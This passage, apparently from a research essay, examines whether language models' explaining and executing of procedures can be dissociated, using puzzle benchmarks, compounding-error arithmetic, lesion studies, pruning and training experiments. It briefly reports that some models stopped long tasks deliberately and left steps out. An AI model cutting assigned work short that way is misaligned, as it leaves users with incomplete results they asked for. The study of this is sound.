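| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
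| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

A model with 99 per cent accuracy per move usually solves the five-disc puzzle and almost never solves the ten-disc one, even though it is equally accurate on each move in both. By the same formula, a model's chance of a perfect run falls to *s* after ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) moves. For the three accuracies in the table, the chance falls to 50 per cent after about 69, 693 and 6,931 moves. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the achievable run about ten times longer, but it may hardly change the score for a three-step explanation.

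### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to argue that models trained to reason at length before answering have basic limitations. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, among others. Most models could use up to 64,000 tokens, and each had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked every move and accepted any legal route to the goal.

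The models solved small versions, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs and soon fell to nearly zero. They used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer as they approached the point of collapse. On the easiest puzzles, versions of the models without extended reasoning did as well or better. More reasoning can therefore lower a score, so two settings of one model could produce a crossover if the extra reasoning helped with executing but harmed explaining.

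The team then put the recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, expecting this to make the task much easier. The models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that they hadn't failed because they didn't know the method, so the result bears more on explaining and executing than the original collapse does.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at most 12 or 13 discs. Lawsen also reported that some models stopped deliberately, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more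 pairs and a boat for three, but Apple's team had counted these cases as failures.

The objection about River Crossing was correct, but the token limit can't explain the main result. A complete list of moves for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models misjudge how many tokens they have. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens, found that no answers were cut off, and also concluded that token limits weren't the main problem.

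Some models do stop early. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, two models were 57 and 54 percentage points less likely to carry out every step when a procedure had 95 steps instead of 5. For the second model, nearly all of the drop came from leaving steps out. Other models in the same test barely changed.

Lawsen's last argument was that the same models succeed if they can answer in code. When asked for a program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. There were too few trials to estimate a success rate reliably. More importantly, a model that writes a program is explaining the procedure, which the computer then executes. The result is good evidence that the models could explain the procedure, but not that they could execute it themselves.

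Shojaee and colleagues answered the criticisms in a revised version. They removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that the models already failed River Crossing at three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within the first hundred or so of 1,023 moves with ten.

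These early mistakes are evidence against the token limit as the explanation, but a small error rate compounding over many moves would also produce them. With a 1 per cent error rate, the first mistake comes at move 100 on average, but about 40 per cent of runs go wrong in the first 50 moves and 37 per cent get past 100. Two runs at the same error rate could therefore easily differ as much as the results Shojaee and colleagues found inconsistent, where Claude could fail before move 50 with 12 discs but get past move 100 with 10.

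The team also had DeepSeek-R1 choose its most probable token every time, which removes the randomness from its answers. The model then collapsed at eight discs instead of nine, so random sampling wasn't the main cause. But a model's most probable move can still be wrong, and these mistakes also compound.

Another reply concerned the supplied algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places, to test whether the lack of benefit was special to a famous puzzle. They again found no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping was a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, which makes it the better test of executing.

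### Does the puzzle's size matter, or the length of the answer?

A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs. If "nearly perfect" means 95 per cent, the same accuracy per move would give a 66 per cent success rate with eight discs, far above what the model achieved. Its moves must have become less reliable, either because the puzzle was bigger or because the answer was longer.

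*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates these by always using ten discs and asking for only the first *c* moves. The discs carried shuffled labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as *c* increased, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. The paper also tested models on choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum. Models can easily state the algorithm, and the prompt supplied it, but accuracy still fell as the list got longer.

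Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, instead asked for one move at a time. They sent each request to a fresh copy of the model, along with the strategy, the current positions of the discs and the previous move. The error rate then stayed about the same as the number of discs increased. Together, the two experiments suggest that the errors come mostly from the length of the answer and that the number of discs has little effect.

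The team used this method to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, whose error rate was roughly one in a thousand. At that rate, a single run would contain about 1,000 mistakes. For each move, their program discarded answers that were badly formatted or very long, then collected more until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has only one wrong competitor and errors are independent, the chance that the wrong one wins is

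1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))³).

With *p* at 0.999, the chance of an error on any single move is about one in a billion, so the chance of any mistake in the whole solution is about 0.1 per cent. The system made all the moves without an error. Errors weren't completely independent, since one move took 18 rounds of voting.

This result depended partly on the surrounding program, which kept track of the positions, divided up the work and counted the votes, but gpt-4.1-mini chose every move. Another model's failure at ten discs in one long answer doesn't show that it can't carry out the steps of the algorithm. Meyerson and colleagues also report that models most often suggested the supplied strategy when they had to come up with their own, so explaining wasn't the obstacle either.

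A replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, seems to conflict with this. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked the model for a few moves at a time, with ten trials at each size, and it still failed at around eight discs. They attributed the failure partly to its reasoning. However, errors still compound when the answer is split into batches, because one bad move in any batch ruins the solution. They also reused Apple's prompts with minor changes, so the model probably had to work out its place in the solution at the start of each batch. Meyerson's team, by contrast, supplied a strategy and the previous move.

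Their River Crossing results show that length isn't the only thing that makes a puzzle hard. With a boat for four, Gemini reliably solved a version with 100 pairs, which takes up to 200 moves. Its worst results came with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. Comparing the two scores at equal length therefore controls for length, but the difficulty of each move still has to be matched separately.

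### Executing with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires neither planning nor knowledge remembered from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (40) and "chair" (−15), the correct answers are 40 and 25.

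All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models got worse at the additions themselves as the conversation went on, although a constant accuracy of about 95.5 per cent per turn would also produce a failure rate that high. The researchers scored each addition separately, so a wrong total on one turn didn't automatically make the next turn wrong.

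To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones with a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, the model still did worse than on the first turn, which they attribute to the longer context. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong. They call this second effect *self-conditioning* and suggest that it arises because training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

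The two effects have different remedies. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 if the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Asking models without reasoning to check their earlier work didn't fully solve the problem, but deleting older turns from the context helped. Deleting turns only works in tasks like this one, where the latest total contains everything the model needs.

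Self-conditioning is hard to explain by a shortage of any single resource. Two conversations can have the same number of tokens and turns and leave the model the same amount of room, yet produce different scores because one contains more mistakes.

Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one turn, which the researchers measured as the longest list of words it could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get beyond six words. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. An evaluator who switched reasoning off could therefore find a large gap between explaining and executing that disappears when reasoning is on.

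Sinha and colleagues conclude that failing a long task isn't evidence that a model can't reason. Their experiment shows that a model can fail even when it is given the whole plan. But the experiment doesn't measure explaining, because the researchers wrote the plan and never asked the models to state it.

### Models in late 2026

Recent models handle much longer and harder tasks, but they still score lower as tasks get longer. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides command-line tasks into segments and measures how often models pass each one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 88 per cent per segment and got through six segments 47 per cent of the time. GLM-5.3-Flash's figures were 74 and 16 per cent, so a 14-point difference per segment became a roughly threefold difference over six. Both figures for each model are calculated from the same pass rates, so their agreement with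 the compounding formula isn't evidence that the errors are independent. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 44 per cent of the tasks overall. All six models attempted 90 of the tasks, and none of them passed 29 of those.

Newer models can also get more done within the same time limit by wasting fewer steps. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which allowed three hours per task, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 of 77 tasks. On reconstruction tasks, its solutions took a median of 67 steps, compared with 37 for the newer GPT-6 Astra. In the first 40 steps of longer runs, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated earlier ones, compared with 28 per cent of Astra's.

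Tools make a similar difference. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. When the same model worked through Codex CLI, a coding agent, its score fell much less.

### Varying the budget

These results imply that any claimed gap needs a control. The evaluator gives both tests at several budgets, changing one resource at a time, and plots both scores against that resource. The invented scores below are for two models that have the same scores on both tests at the smallest budget.

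| Token budget | Explaining, both models | Executing, model F | Executing, model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| 16,000 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| 64,000 | 90 | 90 | 50 |

Model F's gap was an artifact of limited resources. If Model G finished its answers with tokens to spare, a token shortage alone didn't cause its gap, but it could still have run short of something else, such as usable context. The evaluator should record whether each failed run ended with a wrong move, a cut-off answer or a decision to stop.

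The second part of the control is to compare tasks of equal length. Solving the three-disc puzzle takes seven moves, which is about as long as a short explanation, but the model may have memorised that solution. It is better to start the model at a random point in the ten-disc solution, with shuffled labels, and ask for the next seven moves. *LEAD* (2026) also has models write the new positions after each move, so that the evaluator can distinguish choosing a wrong move from losing track of the discs.

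The evaluator can then use the short test to predict the result of the long one. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of single moves right should solve the ten-disc puzzle about 36 per cent of the time if its failures come only from single-move errors accumulating. If it does, the long test adds no information about its ability beyond what the short test showed. If it succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, the extra failures need another explanation, and the evaluator can replace the model's earlier moves with correct ones to test whether its own mistakes are causing them.

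Both tests should also allow the same tools. If a model can run code, it may write a correct program that earns full marks for explaining and then produces every move, so the evaluator should report those results separately from results where the model makes the moves itself.

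## What can replace the brain lesion when the subject is a model?

Evaluators with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can copy the model, change one thing in the copy and give both versions the same tests. Neuropsychologists seldom have a patient's scores from before the stroke, disease or surgery that caused the damage, so they compare one patient with another. Evaluators can also compare different models, but two models from different companies differ in size, training data and much else, and any of these differences could be why one explains better.

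A double dissociation requires one change that affects only the explaining score and another that affects only the executing score, but neither change has to cause damage. In the sugar factory task, practice improved only people's control of the system, and instruction improved only their answers about it. Every change available for a model, however, also disturbs something else.

### Disabling parts of the model

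The attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer layer multiply activations by matrices of weights, and the simplest lesion is to set some of those weights to zero.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about a billion parameters each, one matrix in one layer at a time. They tested seven kinds of matrix, four from attention and three from the feed-forward part, at five severities from 0 to 100 per cent of the matrix's weights. The models then did 20 short language tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked their answers for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

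Attention and feed-forward lesions did about the same amount of harm, causing at least one symptom in 56.8 and 59.4 per cent of answers respectively. Feed-forward lesions produced more answers that were vague, formulaic or off the subject, while attention lesions did more harm to fluency and the sounds of words. These differences in symptoms were only a few percentage points, but they remained when the team compared lesions with similar numbers of symptoms.

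Neither kind of lesion made the models much like patients. The table compares the lesioned models with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a database of speech by people with aphasia. A sixth of those texts came from healthy speakers.

| Symptom | Human texts | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
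| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The loops matter for anyone who wants to test explaining. A model that keeps repeating a phrase can't produce a hundred-word account of long division, but it might still get a one-digit answer right. A lesion that causes loops could therefore look like a selective loss of explaining. (Roll and colleagues had the models pick the most probable token every time, which encourages loops.)

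Larger models are also harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, disabling a component in a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, so the team had to damage several layers at once. If a small lesion leaves both scores unchanged, the rest of the model may be making up for the missing part.

### Why a lesion needs a random control

Researchers can look for the units that seem to serve a particular ability instead of damaging matrices one by one. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this with a method borrowed from brain imaging. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and picked out the units that responded most selectively to the sentences. They then set those units to zero and, in a separate test, zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen units.

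Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral 7B still did so with a random 1 per cent of its units disabled, but when the 1 per cent most selective for language were disabled instead, it wrote "foxfool" and then "fool" repeatedly. Across ten models, disabling 0.125 per cent of the units lowered scores on language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations if the units were language-selective and 0.1 if they were random.

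The random control is essential because any damage may lower one score more than the other. Suppose that disabling some chosen units lowers a model's explaining score from 90 to 60 and its executing score from 90 to 85. If disabling equally many random units gives average scores of 62 and 84, then the explaining test is just more sensitive to damage, and the chosen units have no selective effect on explaining. The evaluator needs several random draws because a single one might include an important unit.

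Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, show how badly a lesion study could mislead without this control. They looked for units that serve mathematics by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for units that serve reasoning about other people's beliefs by comparing two kinds of story. They then disabled 1 per cent of the units in 16 models. Disabling the chosen units did no significantly greater harm than disabling random ones (15 draws per model). On one mathematics test, disabling the least active units did more harm than disabling the most active. Disabling the units chosen for arithmetic also harmed reasoning about beliefs more than disabling the units chosen for that reasoning. A unit can evidently be active during a task without being needed for it.

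Random units can also be too weak a control. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, point out that a few units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Disturbing these units severely impairs almost everything a model does, and a random sample will usually miss most of them. They suspect that AlKhamissi's language units included some. AlKhamissi's team ranked units by a *t*-value, which divides the difference in activation between sentences and non-words by its variability, so large activations alone shouldn't have put a unit on the list. But a unit with very large activations could still have been selected if it responded consistently. Control units should therefore match the chosen units in activation size as well as number.

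Hanna and colleagues also object to zeroing. Activations are rarely zero in normal use, so setting one to zero can put the model in a state that did not occur in training, and the model's score may fall even if the disabled unit did nothing useful. Replacing an activation with its average disturbs the model less. *Activation patching* is better still because it keeps each unit within its normal range, by replacing the activation with the value it takes on a similar prompt with a different answer.

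### Lesions that a search has found

Roll and colleagues made lesions systematically and then looked at their effects. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), an October study of 11 models, describes starting from a symptom instead and searching for a lesion that produces it. The models had to tell the story of Cinderella or say how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The second task is a simple test of explaining, which lesion studies rarely include.

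The search looked for attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, that could be disabled to make a model's answers resemble aphasic speech. The target was the halting, ungrammatical speech of Broca's aphasia, the fluent but largely meaningless speech of Wernicke's aphasia, or aphasic speech of any type. A program disabled each head in turn and ranked the heads by how far this moved the answer towards the target, as measured by a trained classifier. It then disabled heads cumulatively from the top of the list until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50 per cent, and finally restored any heads it could without losing the effect.

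The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and the study concludes that language functions can be isolated to separate circuits. Its other results suggest that the circuits are much less separate. The Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times the overlap expected by chance. On new prompts, the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. The lesions still impaired the model, and its median score on 15 short questions fell from 8.5 to 4. The search had found heads whose removal made one particular answer resemble the intended aphasia but made the model worse at language in general.

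An evaluator who searched for attention heads whose removal spoils a model's explanation of long division would face the same risk. The evaluator has to measure the lesion's effect on different questions from the ones used to choose it.

The study also tried *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations without changing its weights. The intended type appeared in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, so steering was far more specific than removing heads. But when the researchers used steering to reverse the lesions, removing the relevant pattern eliminated the symptom in 53 of 54 cases and removing a random one did so in 50 or 51, mostly because the answers turned into gibberish. In the grid-world study, too, a random pattern changed gpt-oss-20b's moves as often as a meaningful one.

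This study and Roll's conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Some lesions imitate a type of aphasia, but typical lesions do not. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) also reports that targeted damage produces more aphasia-like answers than random damage of the same size.

### From damage to circuits

A lesion can show that a part is necessary for a task, but not that it is sufficient. Hanna and colleagues tested sufficiency by keeping a small *circuit* of connections intact and corrupting everything else. They compared five formal tasks with five functional ones. The formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, are about the form of language. The functional tasks include remembering which object is in which box.

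Given "The keys on the cabinet", for example, a model should continue with "are". The researchers ran the model on this phrase, but outside the circuit they substituted activations from "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the model still prefers "are", the circuit is enough for the task. They measured this with

*F* = (*m*_circuit − *m*_corrupted) / (*m*_full − *m*_corrupted),

where *m* is the strength of the preference for the right answer. If the intact model scores 0.8, the fully corrupted model −0.8 and the circuit 0.56, then *F* is 1.36 / 1.6, or 0.85. The researchers took the smallest circuit that reached this level for each task, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They then compared the circuits in two ways, by the connections they shared and by how well one task's circuit performed another task.

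| Tasks compared | Shared connections (median) | *F* on the other task (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The first measure shows little sign of two separate systems, because formal circuits have little more in common with each other than with functional ones. The second does suggest a division, although a circuit for one task works poorly even on other tasks of the same kind. Hanna and colleagues consider the second measure better because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. For explaining and executing, the equivalent would be to find a circuit that executes a step of long division and test whether it can also explain that step.

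The closest equivalent to a double dissociation by lesion comes from a study of larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains. For each task, they estimated which feed-forward neurons mattered most, disabled the top 0.1 per cent by activation patching, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks.

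| Domain of the disabled neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Accuracy before the lesions was similar in all four domains, from 81 to 85 per cent. The lesions also serve as controls for one another. They are stricter controls than lesions of random neurons because they are all the same size and remove neurons that matter for something. Disabling the language neurons barely affected reasoning, so losing 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons, even important ones, doesn't damage every ability.

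How selective a lesion looks can still depend on how researchers choose the neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes lesions aimed at Chinese or English in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English neurons had no reliably selective effect in 12 of them. Ranking the neurons differently reversed this asymmetry. A researcher who uses only one ranking method could therefore find one half of a double dissociation and miss the other.

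### Separating explaining from language in general

Han's result is a problem for anyone who wants to lesion a model's ability to explain. If a model explains long division in words and executes it in digits, disabling its language neurons will probably impair the explanation but not the calculation. That would only reproduce the known split between language and arithmetic. Someone with aphasia may likewise be unable to tell you how to make a sandwich but still make one easily.

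One check is to have the model also explain the procedure in code. Han and colleagues found that mathematics and code share many neurons, so a lesion that impairs explanations in both words and code is harder to attribute to language. Another check is to ask the model to explain something unrelated, such as how a bill becomes law. If the lesion impairs that explanation just as much, it isn't specific to the procedure.

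Activation patching also needs paired prompts with short answers. For executing, one pair could ask how many times 37 goes into 131 (3) and into 151 (4). For explaining, the model could complete the sentence "If the product is larger than the number being divided, the next digit to try should be" with "smaller". The paired sentence would begin "If the remainder is larger than the divisor", and the answer would be "larger". This tests only a small part of a full explanation, but it puts the two tests in nearly the same format and prevents repetition loops from determining the result.

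Sometimes a model already lacks a component. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, used LLaVA 1.6, which names pictures but has no stage that assembles the sounds of words. They predicted that adding noise to its weights would make it fail on the same pictures as patients for errors of meaning but not for errors of sound. In a comparison with 88 patients, six of eight error categories matched, and the other two were the ones they had predicted would not. The method works only if researchers know which component is missing, and no one has identified one that only explaining or only executing would need.

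### Pruning

Pruning removes weights throughout a model, usually the ones that seem to matter least, to reduce the memory and computation it needs. In 2023 Tian Jin and colleagues found that pruning harms a model's recall of facts well before it harms *in-context learning*, the ability to use information and examples in the prompt. This is a single dissociation, which could occur even if both abilities rely on the same resource, because storing facts may take more of the model's capacity than using a prompt does.

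In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues reported a more selective method, which removes the parts of the weights most associated with memorised text. Models lost much of what they could recite but kept their ability to reason. However, they also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, so it is hard to predict how the method would affect long division. The textbook account of the procedure and the multiplication tables needed to carry it out are both memorised text, so the scores for explaining and executing might both fall.

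Pruning has the advantage that evaluators can apply it gradually. They can remove 10 per cent of the weights, then 20, and plot the explaining and executing scores at each step. As a control, they can remove the same number of randomly chosen weights from another copy of the model. If explaining always fails first, however they choose the weights, the explaining test is probably just more sensitive to pruning.

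### Training on explanations or on worked examples

Training is the closest equivalent of the sugar factory experiment. The evaluator invents a procedure, so that the model can't already know it, and makes two copies of the model. One copy trains only on explanations of the procedure, with no worked examples, and the other trains only on worked examples, with no general statement of the method. Both copies are then tested on explaining the procedure and on executing it.

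A crossover would not be surprising here, because most learners do best at what they have practised. It is more informative to test whether training on one task helps with the other. If explaining and executing draw on the same knowledge, the copy trained only on explanations should get better at executing, and the copy trained only on examples should get better at explaining. If both copies learned what they were taught but neither improved at the other task, that would be much stronger evidence of separation than a crossover. A third copy, trained for just as long on a different procedure, would show how much training changes the scores in general.

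The evidence so far suggests some transfer between explaining and executing. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) reports that models can execute algorithms after training on the instructions, written as either code or ordinary prose. They are less reliable than when the instructions are in the prompt, and less accurate when they answer immediately than when they write out the steps. They can also combine two programs they learned separately. In the other direction, Plunkett's experiment showed that GPT-4o could report the weights behind a set of choices after training only on the choices. Each result makes a complete separation unlikely, though a partial one remains possible.

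Training on worked examples can teach a model to follow a procedure very precisely. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to imitate records of a task being done, either by an algorithm that checks ten features one at a time and then commits to an answer, or by much larger language models. Models trained on the algorithm's records scored between 69 and 97 per cent, depending on the random seed, and copied its pattern of ten checks exactly. Those trained on the larger models' records scored between 36 and 53 per cent.

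A model like this could be a good subject for the missing half of the double dissociation, because it reliably carries out a fixed procedure that the evaluator knows. The evaluator could test whether it can say why there are ten checks, or what to do if there were twelve features. However, each check in the algorithm's records came with a one-line reason, so the training also included some explaining. An evaluator would need to leave those reasons out of the training data.

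### Removing knowledge by further training

Developers sometimes train a model to stop giving certain information, a process called *unlearning*. An evaluator might use it to stop a model from explaining long division and then test whether the model can still divide.

Further training may remove only the model's habit of giving the explanation. The recipe-trained model that stopped writing "garlic" could still predict which ingredients it would leave out. A model trained not to explain long division might still spot a mistake in someone else's explanation, or give the method in code. The training can also teach the model to refuse, or make its answers worse on related subjects such as multiplication.

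The evaluator can test whether the knowledge survived unlearning by teaching the model the explanation again. If a handful of examples restores it, while a model that never knew the procedure needs hundreds, the knowledge was probably still there. As a control, the evaluator can put another copy of the model through the same amount of unlearning on an unrelated subject and then test its long division.

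### Supplying the procedure in the prompt

The least invasive intervention is to put the procedure in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. People who can use a model but can't see inside it can also do this. *From Execution to Capability* (July 2026) describes such an experiment on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems divided into smaller steps.

The researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B on some of the problems and compared its successes with its failures. From these they derived written procedures for avoiding common mistakes, for example with array shapes or values passed from one step to the next. They then gave the procedures to both this model and the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

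| Model | Procedures supplied? | Problems solved (of 80) | Steps solved (of 338) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 7 | 101 |
| | Yes | 7 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | No | 12 | 144 |
| | Yes | 17 | 157 |

The larger model solved five more problems, while the smaller model solved no more than before, even though the procedures were based on the smaller model's own mistakes. Five is a small number, but three of those problems were among the 30 the researchers had set aside, so the procedures also helped with problems they weren't based on.

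The researchers define this "abstraction–execution gap" by how much the procedures helped, not by whether either model could put them into its own words. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the 9B model understood the procedures but couldn't carry them out, or didn't understand them at all.

Asking the model to restate the steps wouldn't show whether it can explain them, since it could copy them from the prompt. A fairer test would ask something the text doesn't directly answer, such as what the procedure implies for an array with one more dimension. Adding the procedure also makes the prompt longer, which can affect a small model whatever the added text contains. An equally long procedure for a different kind of problem would control for this, as a random lesion would in a brain study.

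The researchers then trained the 9B model on solutions that the 27B model had written with the procedures in view. Without any procedures in its prompt, the trained model solved 16 of the 80 problems. A copy trained on solutions that the 27B model had written without the procedures solved 11, which is a good control for the effect of training in general. On the 30 held-out problems, however, the two models solved only 3 and 2, against 1 before training, and the first got slightly fewer individual steps right than the original model had. When the researchers put the procedures back in its prompt, it did worse. The model had learned something from the worked solutions that it hadn't learned from the written procedures, but nobody tested whether it could explain what it had learned.

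### What a convincing pair of interventions must show

Each intervention must change one score, leave the other roughly unchanged, and be more selective than a random change of the same size. The invented scores below meet all three conditions.

| Version of the model | Explaining | Executing |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80 | 80 |
| Change aimed at explaining | 45 | 78 |
| Random change of the same size | 74 | 73 |
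| Change aimed at executing | 77 | 40 |
| Random change of the same size | 75 | 72 |

The first change lowers the model's explaining score by 35 points, whereas a random change lowers it by 6. The first change also harms executing less than the random change does. The second change shows the reverse pattern, so the two changed copies form a crossover.

Two lesions are the same size if they affect the same number of units with activations of similar magnitude, and two training interventions are the same size if they use the same number of examples and steps. Changes matched in this way can still do very different amounts of damage, so it helps to check how well each changed copy of the model predicts ordinary text unrelated to the procedure.

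Showing that a score has stayed the same takes more questions than showing that it has collapsed. With 100 questions and a score of 80 per cent, the standard error is 4 points. If the two versions of the model answer separate sets of 100 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a real loss of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 questions each, the standard error of the difference falls below 2 points.

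No published study seems to have shown such a pair for explaining and executing. Han and colleagues used the closest method, with lesions that have opposite effects and each spare the other domains, but they compared language with kinds of reasoning. Other studies change how well a model executes a procedure, by training it or supplying the steps, but most don't test whether the model can explain the procedure before and after the change.

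## Does a double dissociation prove that there are two mechanisms?

Suppose one change to a model lowers only its explaining score, and another lowers only its executing score. The natural conclusion is that the model explains with one mechanism and executes with another. This assumes that a system consists of parts with different functions and, as *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* makes explicit, that damage can disable one part and leave the rest intact. On these assumptions, if two tasks relied equally on the same parts, damage that ruined one should ruin the other, unless one was harder. A difference in difficulty could explain one of the two results but not both, so each task must need something that the other doesn't.

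This is a reasonable argument but not a proof, and researchers have built systems for which it gives the wrong answer.

### A circuit with no module for either task

Chater and Ganis tested the argument on a system they understood completely, a small electronic circuit of the kind that stores one bit in a computer's memory. The circuit performed two tasks on a stream of the letters *a* and *b*, and a control signal switched it between them. In repetition, it output each letter as it arrived, while in rehearsal it held the letter present at a certain moment and ignored the rest. Chater and Ganis worked out what would happen if they cut each wire in turn or broke each gate in various ways.

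| Effect of the lesion | Number of lesions |
|---|---|
| Repetition lost, rehearsal intact | 5 |
| Rehearsal lost, repetition intact | 9 |
| Both lost | 16 |

The circuit consists of two AND gates, two OR gates and three NOT gates. If these form larger units at all, one lets letters in and the other stores the current letter, and both tasks use both units. Someone who saw only the results would probably infer a repetition module, a rehearsal module and a switch that chooses between them.

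The symptoms help explain why the argument fails. In all five cases where only repetition failed, the output stayed at *b* after the first *b* arrived. The damage had evidently broken the circuit's route from *b* back to *a*. Rehearsal also needs that route if the circuit has to pick up an *a* after a *b*, but not if it starts at *a* and holds a single letter. The supposed repetition module was therefore a shared part that the rehearsal test didn't exercise.

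The inference works better for the lesions that abolish only rehearsal. The circuit stores a letter by feeding its output back into itself through two wires. Cutting either wire abolishes rehearsal but not repetition, because repetition gets a new letter at every step and doesn't require storage. The two wires therefore matter for only one task, even though the units they belong to serve both.

Two tasks can dissociate even if they share nearly everything. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) gives the example of one person who can eat peanuts but not prawns and another who can eat prawns but not peanuts, even though neither has separate digestive systems for the two foods.

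Chater also shows that two tasks can doubly dissociate even if they normally work the same way, as long as they have different back-ups. Most people stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures the right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write legibly, while someone who injures a leg can still write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. Similarly, a language model that loses its usual way of dividing might still get the right answer by repeated subtraction but have no back-up for explaining long division.

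### Damaged networks

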